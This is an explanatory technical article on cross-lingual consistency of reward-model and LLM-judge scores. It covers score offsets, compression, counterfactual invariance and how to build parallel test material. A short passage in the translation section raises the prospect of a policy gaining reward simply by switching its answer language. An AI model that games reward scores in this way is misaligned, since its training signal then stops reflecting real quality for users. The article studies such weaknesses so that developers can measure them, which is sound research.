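# Cross-lingual consistency of reward model scores for equivalent content

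## Reward models and what equal scores across languages would mean

A reward model is trained to take a prompt and a response and return one number, an estimate of how well people would like the response. Developers of large language models use these scores to decide which behaviour to reinforce during training and which outputs to keep. They train and test reward models mostly on English text, but the language models that learn from the scores answer in dozens of languages. A reward model is cross-lingually consistent if it gives the same score to equivalent content in different languages, such as an English prompt and response and a Hindi translation that keeps their meaning. "The same score" can be defined in several ways, and a reward model may meet one definition but not another.

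### How a reward model learns to score

Reward models learn from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. A person or an AI picks the better one, called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. As Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, developers then attach a small layer to an existing language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, the raw score.

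The link between raw scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the raw score of response A. The probability that people prefer A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 2 points corresponds to about 88%, and a lead of 4 points to about 98%. Training adjusts the model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs,

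loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses tie, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Most of what can go wrong between languages follows from the loss's dependence on these differences.

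An LLM judge does a similar job without this training. It is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to grade a response or pick the better of two. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested both reward models and LLM judges in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*. They gave the judges instructions in each test language and asked for a whole number from 1 to 5. The reward models received only the conversation and returned a continuous number on a scale with no natural zero.

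Terminology in this field is not settled. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes prompted judges and scalar reward models from "generative reward models", which write out a judgment before giving a preference. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) counts prompted judges as generative reward models too. The simplest convention is to keep "reward model" for the trained scorer that returns a number, and to use "evaluator" when a statement applies to both reward models and LLM judges.

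### What developers do with the score

The best-known use of reward models is in reinforcement learning. The language model in training, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training started with.

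In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy's weights do not change. Developers also use this kind of ranking in rejection sampling, which *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes as using a reward model to rank a model's completions and produce a high-quality dataset for further training.

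The remaining use is filtering by a threshold. A developer sets a cut-off, keeps every response with a raw score above it, and discards the rest. The share of responses kept is the acceptance rate. Safety filters and the selection of training examples can both work this way.

These uses depend on different properties of the score. Best-of-N requires only that the responses to one prompt be ranked correctly. Reinforcement learning generally also depends on how far apart the scores are. A threshold depends on the raw score, so a change of language can cause errors that no ranking test would detect.

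### Same verdict, same gap, same raw score

Testing this requires parallel content, which is the same prompt and response in several languages with the same intended meaning. To build M-RewardBench, a multilingual test set for reward models, Gureja and colleagues translated an English benchmark with Google Translate. They had people evaluate the translations and removed prompts with several translation errors or concepts specific to English.

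Given a parallel pair, one good response and one bad, the weakest form of consistency is the same verdict: the evaluator ranks the good response higher in every language. A stronger form is the same gap, where the good response also leads by the same number of points. The strongest is the same raw score, where each response receives the same number in every language. Equal raw scores guarantee equal gaps, and equal gaps guarantee equal verdicts, but neither guarantee runs the other way. Some invented numbers show how the stronger forms fail while the weaker ones hold:

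| Version | Good response | Bad response | Gap | Agrees with English on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | −1 | 4 | – |
| Language A | 5 | 1 | 4 | verdict and gap |
| Language B | 2 | 0 | 2 | verdict only |
| Language C | 0 | 1 | −1 | nothing |

Suppose a developer keeps every response that scores above 0. This filter keeps only the good response in English but keeps both the good and the bad one in language A, even though the evaluator still ranks them correctly there and by the same margin as in English.

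In a real example from Zhou and colleagues, the prompt was the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The chosen response challenged the premise, and the rejected response accepted it. The reward model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, scored the chosen response higher in both English and Ukrainian. But it gave the rejected response −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a single threshold removed the English version and kept the Ukrainian one. A benchmark that counts correct rankings would mark the model correct in both languages.

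Psychologists met the same problem decades ago with translated questionnaires. They call the standard measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of a trait should have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes a weaker form, metric invariance, under which an item's score must change equally with the trait in every group but may start from a different baseline. This is close to "same gap, different raw score". *Measurement invariance and cross-linguistic validation of the PSS-4 in university context* found this pattern in a short stress questionnaire given in different languages. Requiring item scores to change equally with stress across languages did not significantly worsen the statistical fit (p = 0.38), but requiring equal baselines did (p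 < 0.001), so the average stress levels of the language groups were not strictly comparable. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) write in the editorial *Measurement Invariance* that strict forms of invariance rarely hold. Since carefully designed surveys usually fail to meet this standard, it would be surprising if reward models met it without being designed to.

Score differences between languages are easier to interpret for reward models than for people answering a questionnaire. People who answer a stress questionnaire in different languages may really differ in stress, and the statistician has to separate that difference from the effect of the questionnaire. With parallel content, a reward model scores the same response in both languages, so the quality is equal to the extent that the translation is faithful. According to *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*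 (2026), researchers had not yet systematically applied cross-lingual invariance tests to language model benchmarks.

### A bookkeeping formula

One equation is enough to keep the possible failures apart. For item i (a prompt with one response) in language L,

score(i, L) = offset(L) + slope(L) × quality(i) + interaction(i, L) + noise.

Quality(i) is what the evaluator's scores for item i have in common across languages. It may differ from quality as a careful reader would judge it. For example, an evaluator that overrates long answers equally in every language is perfectly consistent but still wrong. English is the reference language, with an offset of 0 and a slope of 1.

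The offset is a constant added to the score of every response in a language. In the table, Language A has an offset of 2 because both of its scores are 2 points higher than the English ones.

The slope is the rate at which quality turns into score. In language B it is 0.5, so a lead of 4 points in English shrinks to 2. A slope below 1 is compression: good and bad responses lie closer together than they do in English. (Language B also has an offset of 0.5, which is how 3 and −1 become 2 and 0.)

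The interaction is the part of a score that depends on the particular response and the language together. For example, an evaluator might score Japanese and English answers alike on arithmetic but mark down one polite refusal only in Japanese. Over many items in a language, the interactions average to zero and show no trend with quality, because the offset includes any nonzero average and the slope includes any trend. Language C has the same offset and slope as language B, plus an interaction of −2 for the good response and +1 for the bad one.

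Noise is the part of a score that would change on a second try. An LLM judge that samples its answers may grade the same text 4 today and 3 tomorrow. A reward model returns practically the same number for the same text each time, but a second, equally faithful translation might score a little differently.

Subtracting the score of the rejected response from that of the chosen one gives the gap:

gap(L) = slope(L) × (quality(chosen) − quality(rejected)) + difference in interactions + difference in noise.

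The offset drops out of the equation, so a test that only compares two responses in the same language cannot reveal it. The equation also shows that compression cannot reverse a verdict by itself as long as the slope stays positive, but compression does make reversals easier. In language C, the interactions take 3 points off the good response's lead. With a slope of 0.5, the lead falls from 2 points to −1 and the verdict reverses, whereas a slope of 1 would have left a lead of 1 point out of the original 4 and the verdict would have stood.

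The cancellation fails when the two responses are in different languages. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an example from a training method that compares responses in several languages within one group. The method scored each response by its similarity to a reference answer, and the raw score could favour a response in the reference's language over a more informative one in another. The remedy was to correct the scores for each pair of languages.

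Published formulas differ from this one mainly by omitting terms. Zhou and colleagues model a score as the sum of a content term, a baseline for the language, and a term for how unlikely the text is under the underlying language model, with no slope. Yet after they subtracted each language's average, the remaining scores still varied more in English (a standard deviation of 5.92) than in Persian (4.69), and item-by-language interaction accounted for 18.8% of the remaining variance. The difference in spread is only weak evidence of compression, because interaction and noise also widen a distribution, but it is a good reason to include a separate slope term. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, use an additive formula for several judges at once and split the language shift into a part specific to each judge and a part common to all. For a single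 evaluator, the offset contains both parts. The measures that later studies build on these terms differ mainly in which terms they can detect.

### Why training on pairs leaves the offset free

The English pair in the table has scores of 3 and −1, so the chosen response leads by 4 points and the loss is 0.018. Adding 10 points to both scores changes neither the lead nor the loss. Eisenstein and colleagues state the general result that if a reward model r(x, y) fits a set of comparisons, then r(x, y) + C(x) fits them with the same loss, where C(x) is any constant that depends only on the prompt x.

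When the prompt and both responses share a language, a language offset depends only on the prompt and adds the same amount to both scores. A reward model trained on such pairs would therefore fit them equally well if it gave 10 more points to everything in Hindi, however many pairs there were. The offset it ends up with depends on things the loss does not control, such as what the network learned before it was trained on comparisons. This explains why offsets are possible, but does not predict whether they will be large or which languages they will favour.

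Unlike the other term, the slope affects the training loss. Halving the lead from 4 points to 2 raises the loss from 0.018 to 0.127, so Hindi pairs in the training data help constrain the Hindi slope. If the training data are all English, they constrain neither Hindi term directly, and both depend on how well the model generalises.

Some training methods do constrain the offset. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of r(chosen) + r(rejected), which pulls the midpoint of each pair's scores towards zero. They wanted to combine scores from several reward models, for example by taking the median, which is meaningless if each model has its own constant. The same penalty would pull scores in different languages towards a common midpoint, provided the training data include those languages. But if the Hindi pairs contained better responses than the English ones, the penalty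 would push Hindi scores too low, because it equalises midpoints regardless of quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as toxic or not toxic, do not have this freedom, because each label directly constrains a score. If annotators were more lenient in one language, the scores would then reflect that leniency. Pairs that mix languages also carry information about offsets, since the two constants no longer cancel. *CroCo* (2026) builds pairs in which the chosen and rejected responses are in different languages, but uses them to tune a policy directly rather than to train a reward model. For a reward model, the benefit would depend on the balance of the pairs. If the chosen response were always the English one, the model could lower its loss just by scoring English responses higher.

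## When a language difference is one the designers would not endorse

Developers train reward models because nobody can read and rate every response that a policy writes. The case against letting the score vary with language follows from that purpose, in four steps:

1. The score stands in for a careful reader's judgment of how good a response is.
2. A translator tries to keep everything that such a reader would judge, including correctness, relevance, completeness and tone. A faithful translation is therefore as good as the original.
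3. The evaluator gives the translation a different score.
4. So the score depends on something other than how good the response is.

Most disputes are about whether a faithful translation is as good as the original. Sometimes it is not, and the designers may want a different score. If it is as good but scores differently, the evaluator has an unendorsed sensitivity, meaning its score depends on a feature that the designers would say should not matter. Language offsets are a likely example, because training on pairs does not constrain them and so probably nobody chose them.

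### Counterfactual invariance

The standard formal statement of this idea comes from research on stress tests, in which a tester alters a detail that should be irrelevant and checks whether a model's output changes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that rates how positive a review is. Replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" should not change its rating.

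Let Z be the feature that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, leaving aside cases of probability zero,

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the definition to reward models, with the prompt and response together as the input. They used it against four known biases: favoring long answers, favoring agreement with the user, relying on shortcut concepts, and discriminating between demographic groups. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests the same kind of invariance for length and agreement with the user.

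The definition applies equally well to language. If Z is the language and f is the raw score, counterfactual invariance means the raw score is the same in every language. But f can be any quantity computed from the scores. If f is the difference between two responses' scores, only that difference must stay the same across languages, and if f is which response scores higher, only the winner must stay the same. A developer can therefore ask for invariance in whichever quantity the system acts on.

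Language is also easier to test than most such features. Veitch and colleagues point out that ordinary data never contain the counterfactual version of a text, so a direct check is impossible. Wang and colleagues give the example of a response of length 100, which is very hard to shorten to 50 without changing anything else. For language, a translator can supply the missing version, though only approximately, because translation errors introduce other differences.

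Without matched versions, researchers must rely on statistical signs of invariance. One sign is that scores have the same distribution in every group. Under some assumptions about the data, every invariant model meets this condition, but a model that is not invariant can meet it too. Suppose an evaluator overrates half of all Hindi responses and underrates the other half by the same amount. The Hindi distribution might look much like the English one even though nearly every Hindi score is wrong. Comparing each response with its own translation would expose the problem.

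Full invariance may be more than a designer wants. Veitch and colleagues divide an input into parts according to whether Z affects them and whether they affect the outcome. When Z is language, there are roughly three parts. The facts and reasoning in a response stay the same under translation. Rhyme and politeness change with the language, and readers care about them. The script and the number of tokens (the pieces into which a language model cuts text) also change, but readers have no reason to care how many tokens an answer takes up. A fully invariant score could use only the facts and reasoning, so it would ignore whether a poem rhymes. Designers usually want a score that ignores script and token count but still reflects rhyme. The mathematics does not determine which features belong in which part. Veitch and colleagues call this "a problem-specific judgement" for the analyst to make.

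They also note that when Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness, an established criterion for automated decisions. Language often correlates with ethnicity and nationality, so a filter that is stricter in one language will also tend to be stricter with some ethnic or national groups.

### Differences that a designer would want

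The simplest exception is a reply in a language the user did not ask for. If someone asks a question in Korean and gets an excellent answer in English, the answer may be useless to them, and a good reward model should give it a lower score. This exception arises when a tester translates the response but not the prompt, and translating both removes it.

The designers would also endorse a score difference caused by a mistranslation. If "take 15 mg" becomes "take 50 mg" in the Polish version, the Polish score should be lower, because the error is in the test material.

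Some qualities of a text depend on the words themselves. A limerick no longer rhymes in plain translation. The joke that six is afraid of seven because seven "ate" nine works only in a language where "ate" sounds like "eight". The idiom "break a leg" wishes an actor luck in English, but a word-for-word version sounds like a threat in many other languages.

Politeness forms raise a subtler problem because the translator has to add information. English has one everyday word for "you", while German has the familiar *du* and the formal *Sie*, and the English original doesn't show which to use. Many customers will find it disrespectful if a bank answers a complaint with *du*. A German version can therefore be worse than its source even if it translates the meaning correctly.

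Finally, the right answer may depend on where the user is. The emergency number is 911 in the United States and Mexico but 112 in Spain, so the Spanish translation of an American answer is correct for a reader in Mexico City and wrong for one in Madrid. Norms also vary by country. Advice to tip a waiter 20% suits New York but not Tokyo. In these cases the designer wants the score to depend on the user's country, and language is only a rough guide to that.

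### A test for sorting cases

One way to sort a new case is to try to describe the difference between the two versions without naming either language. "The reply no longer rhymes", "the dose is wrong" and "the user asked in one language and got an answer in another" all meet this test. If the only difference is that one version is in Hindi, the designers would probably not endorse different scores.

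The tester can then repair the defect and score the response again. The repair might be rewriting the limerick so that it rhymes in Hindi, correcting the dose, or translating the prompt as well as the response. If the score difference disappears, the defect explains it. Any difference that remains is one the designers would not endorse, unless someone can name another reason for it.

A legitimate reason should also apply in both directions. Suppose a Korean reply to an English question scores 2 points less than an English reply would, while an English reply to a Korean question scores only 0.5 points less than a Korean one. If the effects simply add up, there is a mismatch penalty m and a bonus e for writing in English, with

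m + e = 2 and m − e = 0.5.

This gives a penalty of m = 1.25 points for answering in the wrong language and a preference of e = 0.75 points for English. The designers may well endorse the penalty, but they would have a hard time defending the preference for English.

By this test, a stilted translation can legitimately score lower because it reads badly to a native speaker, although the lower score reflects the quality of the translation, not the language. The designers would not endorse a score that rises or falls with how well the underlying language model predicts the text, because no reader would complain that a text was hard for the model to predict.

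Differences that reflect local taste are harder to judge. Suppose Japanese users prefer shorter answers than American users do. "Too long for this audience" is a reason that does not refer to any language, but designers could reasonably disagree about whether a reward model should cater to that preference. The test cannot settle this, so somebody has to ask the designers.

### What developers have published

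Two large developers have published documents that partly answer the question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, allows localisation to override principles above the "guideline" level only to comply with the law. Guidelines are defaults that context alone can override. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing. Matters of style can therefore follow local custom.

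OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that localisation may affect language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the response must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. The company was also piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula. By these standards, a more flattering account of the same event in one language would be unacceptable, but a difference in politeness would be acceptable. So would a different emergency number, because a user in Madrid is in effect asking a different question from a user in Mexico City.

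These commitments cover only the products that OpenAI itself offers to consumers, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages but does not require developers who build on its models to follow the same principles. It also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification.

*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, bases the language of a reply on what the people involved want. In one example, a business using Claude in its product instructs it to respond only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The business may have wanted formality without considering French speakers, or it may have wanted English whatever the user's language. If nothing else settles the question, Anthropic suggests a formal reply in both languages. Businesses may also prevent users from changing the language of replies. An evaluator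 that penalised every reply in a language other than the user's would therefore sometimes be wrong.

Both documents describe how an assistant should behave, so applying them to the reward models that evaluate it is an inference. A reward model that adds a constant to every Hindi score could still help train an assistant that gives the same facts in Hindi as in English, but one that prefers the true answer in English and the false one in Hindi would work directly against OpenAI's rule on facts. The published commitments therefore support giving the same verdict on factual questions in every language much more clearly than they support giving the same raw score. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, including to rank responses, which also concerns verdicts rather than raw scores. Localisation is a deliberate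 adaptation, while a shift in reward scores is usually an accident, so a rule about localisation does not automatically cover score shifts.

### Do evaluators react to content or to surface?

In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared sensitivity to language with sensitivity to something that clearly should matter. Their benchmark, CARB, tests in ten languages whether evaluators can pick the one culturally appropriate response out of four. They took 100 items each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish from CARB's section on everyday cultural knowledge and altered the appropriate response in four ways.

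One item asks, in Chinese, which beliefs about China are true. The original response describes the Chinese as valuing collectivism, harmony and family ties. The first alteration changed the central cultural concept, describing them instead as individualists who value personal space. The other three kept the original claim. One removed the cultural label by replacing "Chinese people" with "people", one translated the response into Spanish, and one rephrased it in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues argue that only the change of concept should matter much, because people do not base their preferences on the other three.

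Of the five reward models tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest CARB score. Its scores changed a lot when the concept changed and only a little with the surface changes. The same was true of the two best of the five LLM judges, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the other four reward models and three judges, surface changes moved the scores more than a change in what the response claimed.

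Part of this result follows from how the benchmark was built. Zhang and colleagues produced CARB's bad responses by giving language models deliberately mismatched cultural references. Evaluators that score high on CARB are therefore those that detect wrong cultural content, and they unsurprisingly detected the changed concept too. Their scores changed little under translation and rephrasing, which is more informative because the way the bad responses were made doesn't guarantee it.

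The translation result has a more serious problem. In the published example, the response is translated into Spanish but the prompt stays in Chinese, so the reply is in a language the user did not ask for. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch lowers scores, because reward models mostly learn from prompts and responses in the same language. They argue that a robust reward model should handle the mismatch anyway, since a user who does not know English may need the answer in another language. But such a user would normally ask for that, and the prompt in the example contains no such request. Some of the drop is therefore legitimate, and the experiment cannot show how much. Their separate test of responses translated into ten languages also keeps the original prompts. Translating the prompts as well would have separated the effect of the language from the effect of the mismatch.

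The figures for the LLM judges need extra caution. In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored each response by adding up the log-probabilities the judge assigned to its tokens, given the prompt, instead of asking the judge for a grade. On samples of 400 items, these scores agreed moderately well with ordinary prompted judgments (rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.71). That supports using the measure to compare responses in one language. Using it across languages is doubtful, because a translation that needs more tokens will tend to have a lower total even if the judge would give it the same grade. The reward models' raw scores are better evidence, though the contrast there is between one strong model and four weaker ones. They do suggest that reward models need not react strongly to surface features, since at least one largely avoided doing so.

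### Do different rating cultures excuse different scores?

People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Zhou and colleagues compare Tabelog, a Japanese restaurant site where 3.5 stars often marks a top restaurant, with Google Maps in the United States, where 4.5 stars is ordinary. Neither group of reviewers is making a mistake. One could argue that a reward model that scores Japanese responses lower is similarly using a Japanese scale, and that requiring equal scores would impose one country's habits on everyone else.

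Whether the difference matters depends on how the ratings are used. Tabelog's strictness doesn't hurt someone who uses only Tabelog to find dinner in Tokyo. But an app that merged both sites and hid every restaurant with fewer than 4 stars would hide the top restaurant in Tokyo and show the ordinary one in America, even though each site's ratings were sound on their own.

Similarly, an offset in Japanese reward scores does no harm as long as Japanese responses are compared only with one another. A developer who applies one cut-off to all languages, or compares Japanese candidates with English ones, needs either equal scores for equivalent content or a reliable way to convert between the scales. Frequent users of both restaurant sites make that conversion themselves, but a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for the difference.

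The analogy is also weaker than it first appears for reward models, most of which learn from choices between two responses rather than from star ratings. A strict annotator and a lenient one who agree on which response is better produce the same training example, so national habits of strictness have no obvious way to influence the reward model. They could more plausibly influence an LLM judge, whose training data includes many reviews, or a reward model trained on ratings of single responses. Even then, the defence would require evidence that the evaluator is strict in the same languages in which people are strict.

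Rating habits could explain at most some kinds of inconsistency. General strictness would produce an offset, and avoiding the ends of the scale would compress the scores. Neither can explain why an evaluator prefers one answer in English and the other in a faithful Japanese translation.

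## Preparing versions of a response that differ only in language

A test of cross-lingual consistency depends on its parallel content, because translating a response can make it better or worse as well as change its language. The tester has to decide which text to translate and who should translate it, then estimate how much translation alone changes the score.

### What to translate

The tester can change the language of the prompt, the response or, for an LLM judge, the grading instructions. Each choice answers a different question:

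| What changes from English to Hindi | Question |
|---|---|
| Prompt and response | Does the same exchange get the same score in both languages? |
| Response only | What does a policy gain or lose by answering an English question in Hindi? |
| Response only, and the prompt asks for Hindi | Does the evaluator prefer one language even when the user has requested the other? |
| A judge's instructions only | Does the judge grade differently when its instructions are in Hindi? |
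| Everything | How would a fully localised judge grade? |

Translating the prompt and response together is the default because it reproduces what a Hindi-speaking user would write and read. Translating only the response adds a penalty for answering in the wrong language, which complicated the CARB experiment. The score difference, including this penalty, is still the right measure for a developer who wants to know whether a policy could gain points by switching languages, since the penalty would apply to the policy's responses too.

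Naming the response language in the prompt removes the mismatch, since a Swahili response, for example, is then what the user asked for. One part of *MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), a multilingual benchmark for evaluators, uses prompts that request a sample reading comprehension test in a particular language. The method suits writing and summarising tasks but would be odd for most everyday questions.

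Studies of LLM judges differ in how they handle the instructions. Gureja and colleagues wrote theirs in English, named the language of the question, and told the judge to check that the responses were in the expected language. Son and colleagues had judges write their feedback in English, because judges perform better that way. Zhou and colleagues translated the instructions into each test language, so in Hindi, for example, their judge scores, unlike their reward-model scores, combine the effects of a Hindi conversation and Hindi instructions.

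A tester can separate the two effects by running all four combinations. Suppose a judge's average score is 3.4 when everything is in English, 3.6 when only the conversation is in Hindi, 3.5 when only the instructions are in Hindi, and 3.9 when both are. Of the 0.5-point rise, the conversation alone accounts for 0.2 and the instructions alone for 0.1. The other 0.2 appears only when both change.

### Machine translation with human checks

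M-RewardBench, the most widely used parallel material, is based on RewardBench, an English benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Gureja and colleagues translated the text with Google Translate, then dropped about 4% of the items, leaving 2,869 in each of 23 languages. Some of the dropped items were about English itself, such as finding rhymes for "moon" or correcting the grammar of an English restaurant review. Others contained material that translation systems handle badly, such as programming documentation and Excel functions.

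The team then checked whether translation had changed which response was better. They showed native speakers a sample of items, with the two responses in random order, and asked which was better. Before the filtering and refinement, the speakers agreed with the original English labels on 84.1% of items in Hindi, 86.7% in Indonesian and 80.0% in Spanish. Afterwards, the figures were 94.2%, 95.3% and 98.0%.

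Only part of that rise can come from better translations. Most of the disagreements were on safety items, where annotators had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Gureja and colleagues discussed these cases with the annotators and updated the labels to match what the items were meant to test. That is a reasonable way to clean up a benchmark, but it means the final percentages do not measure translation quality.

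Agreement on the better response is also weak evidence that translations are suitable for comparing raw scores. If translation makes both responses sound stilted, a native speaker would still pick the same one, but an evaluator could fairly score both lower than the English originals. The check therefore supports using M-RewardBench to compare verdicts more than raw scores.

Gureja and colleagues also translated the benchmark with NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model that they considered weaker than Google Translate. Evaluators were 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate on the Google version. That difference is large compared with the average gap between English and the other languages, which was only about 3 points for LLM judges. Better translations might close much of the remaining gap for these judges, but Gureja and colleagues did not test human translations.

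### Human translation and a shared shuffle

Son and colleagues argue against machine-translating whole preference datasets, because small errors can make the original labels wrong. For the parallel part of MM-Eval, they took 50 tests per language from Belebele, a set of human-translated multiple-choice reading tests in 122 languages.

The chosen response is an intact test with a passage, a question and answer options. Son and colleagues made the rejected response by combining a passage, a question and options that came from different tests and don't fit together. Because they used the same random seed for every language, the rejected Swahili response combines the same pieces as the rejected English one. Within a language, the chosen and rejected responses come from the same translated material, so an evaluator cannot tell them apart by how translated they sound.

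However, the test is narrow. All 50 items are the same kind of task, and their flaws are deliberately obvious so that task difficulty doesn't obscure the effect of language. An evaluator could score reading tests consistently in English and Swahili but score medical advice or polite refusals differently in the two languages. M-RewardBench covers far more kinds of response, but its translations are less reliable.

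The rest of MM-Eval shows how easily a benchmark can lose its parallelism. For the safety items, Son and colleagues translated the harmful responses with Google Translate but had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write the safe ones. They consider this acceptable because the safe responses are also the more fluent ones. That is defensible for a test of accuracy, but it is a problem for a test of consistency because translation quality now correlates with the label, and an evaluator could succeed by preferring fluent text without detecting the harm.

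### The dispute over M-RewardBench's translations

Zhou and colleagues used M-RewardBench to compare raw scores across languages. They say that professional human translators, not machines, translated the text for every language in it. Gureja and colleagues instead describe using Google Translate followed by human checks, and they list human-written translations among the things they did not try. Their account is more credible because they made the benchmark.

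The English responses were the only untranslated ones, and they received the lowest average score from the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested. If professionals had written the other versions, language would be the obvious explanation. But Google Translate produced them, so the low score could be due to either the language or the lack of machine translation.

Translation could also affect the comparison among the other languages. Machine translation is usually worse in languages with little available text, so a link between scores and resource level may partly reflect translation quality. Zhou and colleagues found that lower-resource languages scored higher, which plain translation errors are unlikely to explain, since errors should lower scores. But their finding is for rejected responses, and a bad translation can occasionally hide what was wrong with a response, for example by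 turning precise instructions for something harmful into vague ones. An evaluator might also give higher scores to the style of machine translation.

The score differences are real for these texts, but it is uncertain whether the reward models would score Hindi written by a Hindi speaker as leniently.

### Do evaluators like translated text?

Translationese means traits that mark a text as translated even when its meaning is right, such as borrowed word order or a correct but unusual choice of words. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested whether LLM judges prefer it. They used 200 Belebele items in each of 30 languages, ten from each of three resource levels. For each item, the judge chose between the human-written reference and a version made by machine-translating it into another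 language and back. In one Chinese example, the back-translated version replaces the normal term for a first-class cabin with an odd one.

The researchers kept the two versions within 5% of each other in token count, so that length could not decide the matter. They also showed each pair in both orders and counted only the cases in which the judge chose the same text both times. Their measure is

bias severity = consistent choices of the machine version / all consistent choices.

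If a judge chooses consistently on 160 of 200 items and picks the machine version on 40 of those, its bias severity is 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that judges systematically favour machine-translated text over human references. GPT-4o showed little of this bias in high-resource languages and much more in low-resource ones. The name of the measure makes the bias sound stronger than it sometimes is, because a judge with no preference would score 0.5 on equally good texts. One judge they fine-tuned in the ordinary way scored 0.247 in one test, so it chose the human text about three times out of four. The rise from high-resource to low-resource languages is better evidence of a problem than any score above zero. In some trials, the researchers also put factual errors into the machine version, so preferring it was clearly a mistake.

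The result has two further limits as evidence about reward models. Belebele's non-English references are themselves human translations, so for those languages the experiment compared two kinds of translation. The experiment also tested LLM judges choosing between two texts, and a reward model that scores one text at a time may react differently.

Machine translation can bias accuracy and raw scores in different ways, so a tester cannot assume that it makes a test conservative. Poor translation lowered accuracy on M-RewardBench, which makes an evaluator look worse outside English. If an evaluator gave higher raw scores to translationese, it would look more lenient outside English.

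### Errors that repeat across items

An error in a template is more serious than an error in a single translation, which matters little in a set of thousands. The template error recurs in every item built from the template, and a larger sample does not average it out.

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) built PolyJudge-Uncertain, a benchmark of 5,120 short factual questions with answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). Half of the answers are correct, and half are hedged rather than assertive. In a small pilot, an LLM judge appeared to penalise hedged answers heavily when it graded them one at a time. The penalty largely disappeared after Datta and Baitalik repaired faulty multilingual templates and added quality checks. The judge then graded 99.8% of answers correctly, with no meaningful gap between hedged and assertive answers.

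One effect remained after the repair, a preference for assertive answers. When the judge had to choose between two correct answers that differed only in style, it picked the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases. The study is about hedging, so it doesn't directly measure language offsets. But a tester who had stopped at the pilot would have reported a large multilingual bias that came mostly from the test material.

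Mistakes can also hide a real effect. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, compared how strongly ten language models favour stereotyped sentences in English and seven other languages. In one of the source datasets, the label 0 marks the sentence that goes against the stereotype, which is easy to reverse by mistake. When Kumar deliberately put labelling errors of this kind back into the analysis, every reliable difference between languages disappeared.

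Kumar's study also gives a rough idea of how often Google Translate preserves a small difference between two texts. In 37 of 2,534 translated items, the two sentences became identical and the item was unusable, mostly because the target language does not mark gender on the pronoun. Kumar then used an LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, to check the remaining 2,497 by a strict standard. It rated the contrast as fully kept in 1,729, partly kept in 748, and lost in 20. Some translations turned the name "Ebony" into the wood, and many Korean pairs mixed levels of politeness. The same problem can occur in preference benchmarks when the chosen and rejected responses differ by only a few words. At a minimum, the tester should confirm that the two still differ after translation.

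### A second translator and native readers

The simplest control is to have two translators work independently from the same English text and to score both versions. If their Hindi versions differ by 0.2 points on average, but both score about 1.5 points higher than the English, one translator's habits are unlikely to explain the gap between Hindi and English. The differences on individual items also show how much a score changes between two acceptable translations, which is part of the noise in any comparison between languages.

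Two machine translation systems may translate in similar ways, so it is better to pair a machine translation with a human one. The comparison of Google Translate with NLLB was a version of this control that used two machine systems.

Native speakers can check the quality of each version. For a test of raw scores, they should rate every response separately, because choosing the better of two responses does not show whether both have become worse. Hindi speakers and English speakers may differ in how strictly they rate, so the best raters are bilingual. Each can rate half of the items in English and the other half in Hindi, with the halves swapped for the next rater. Every item then gets ratings in both languages, and each rater's strictness affects the ratings in both. The tester can repeat the analysis on the items whose two versions received similar ratings.

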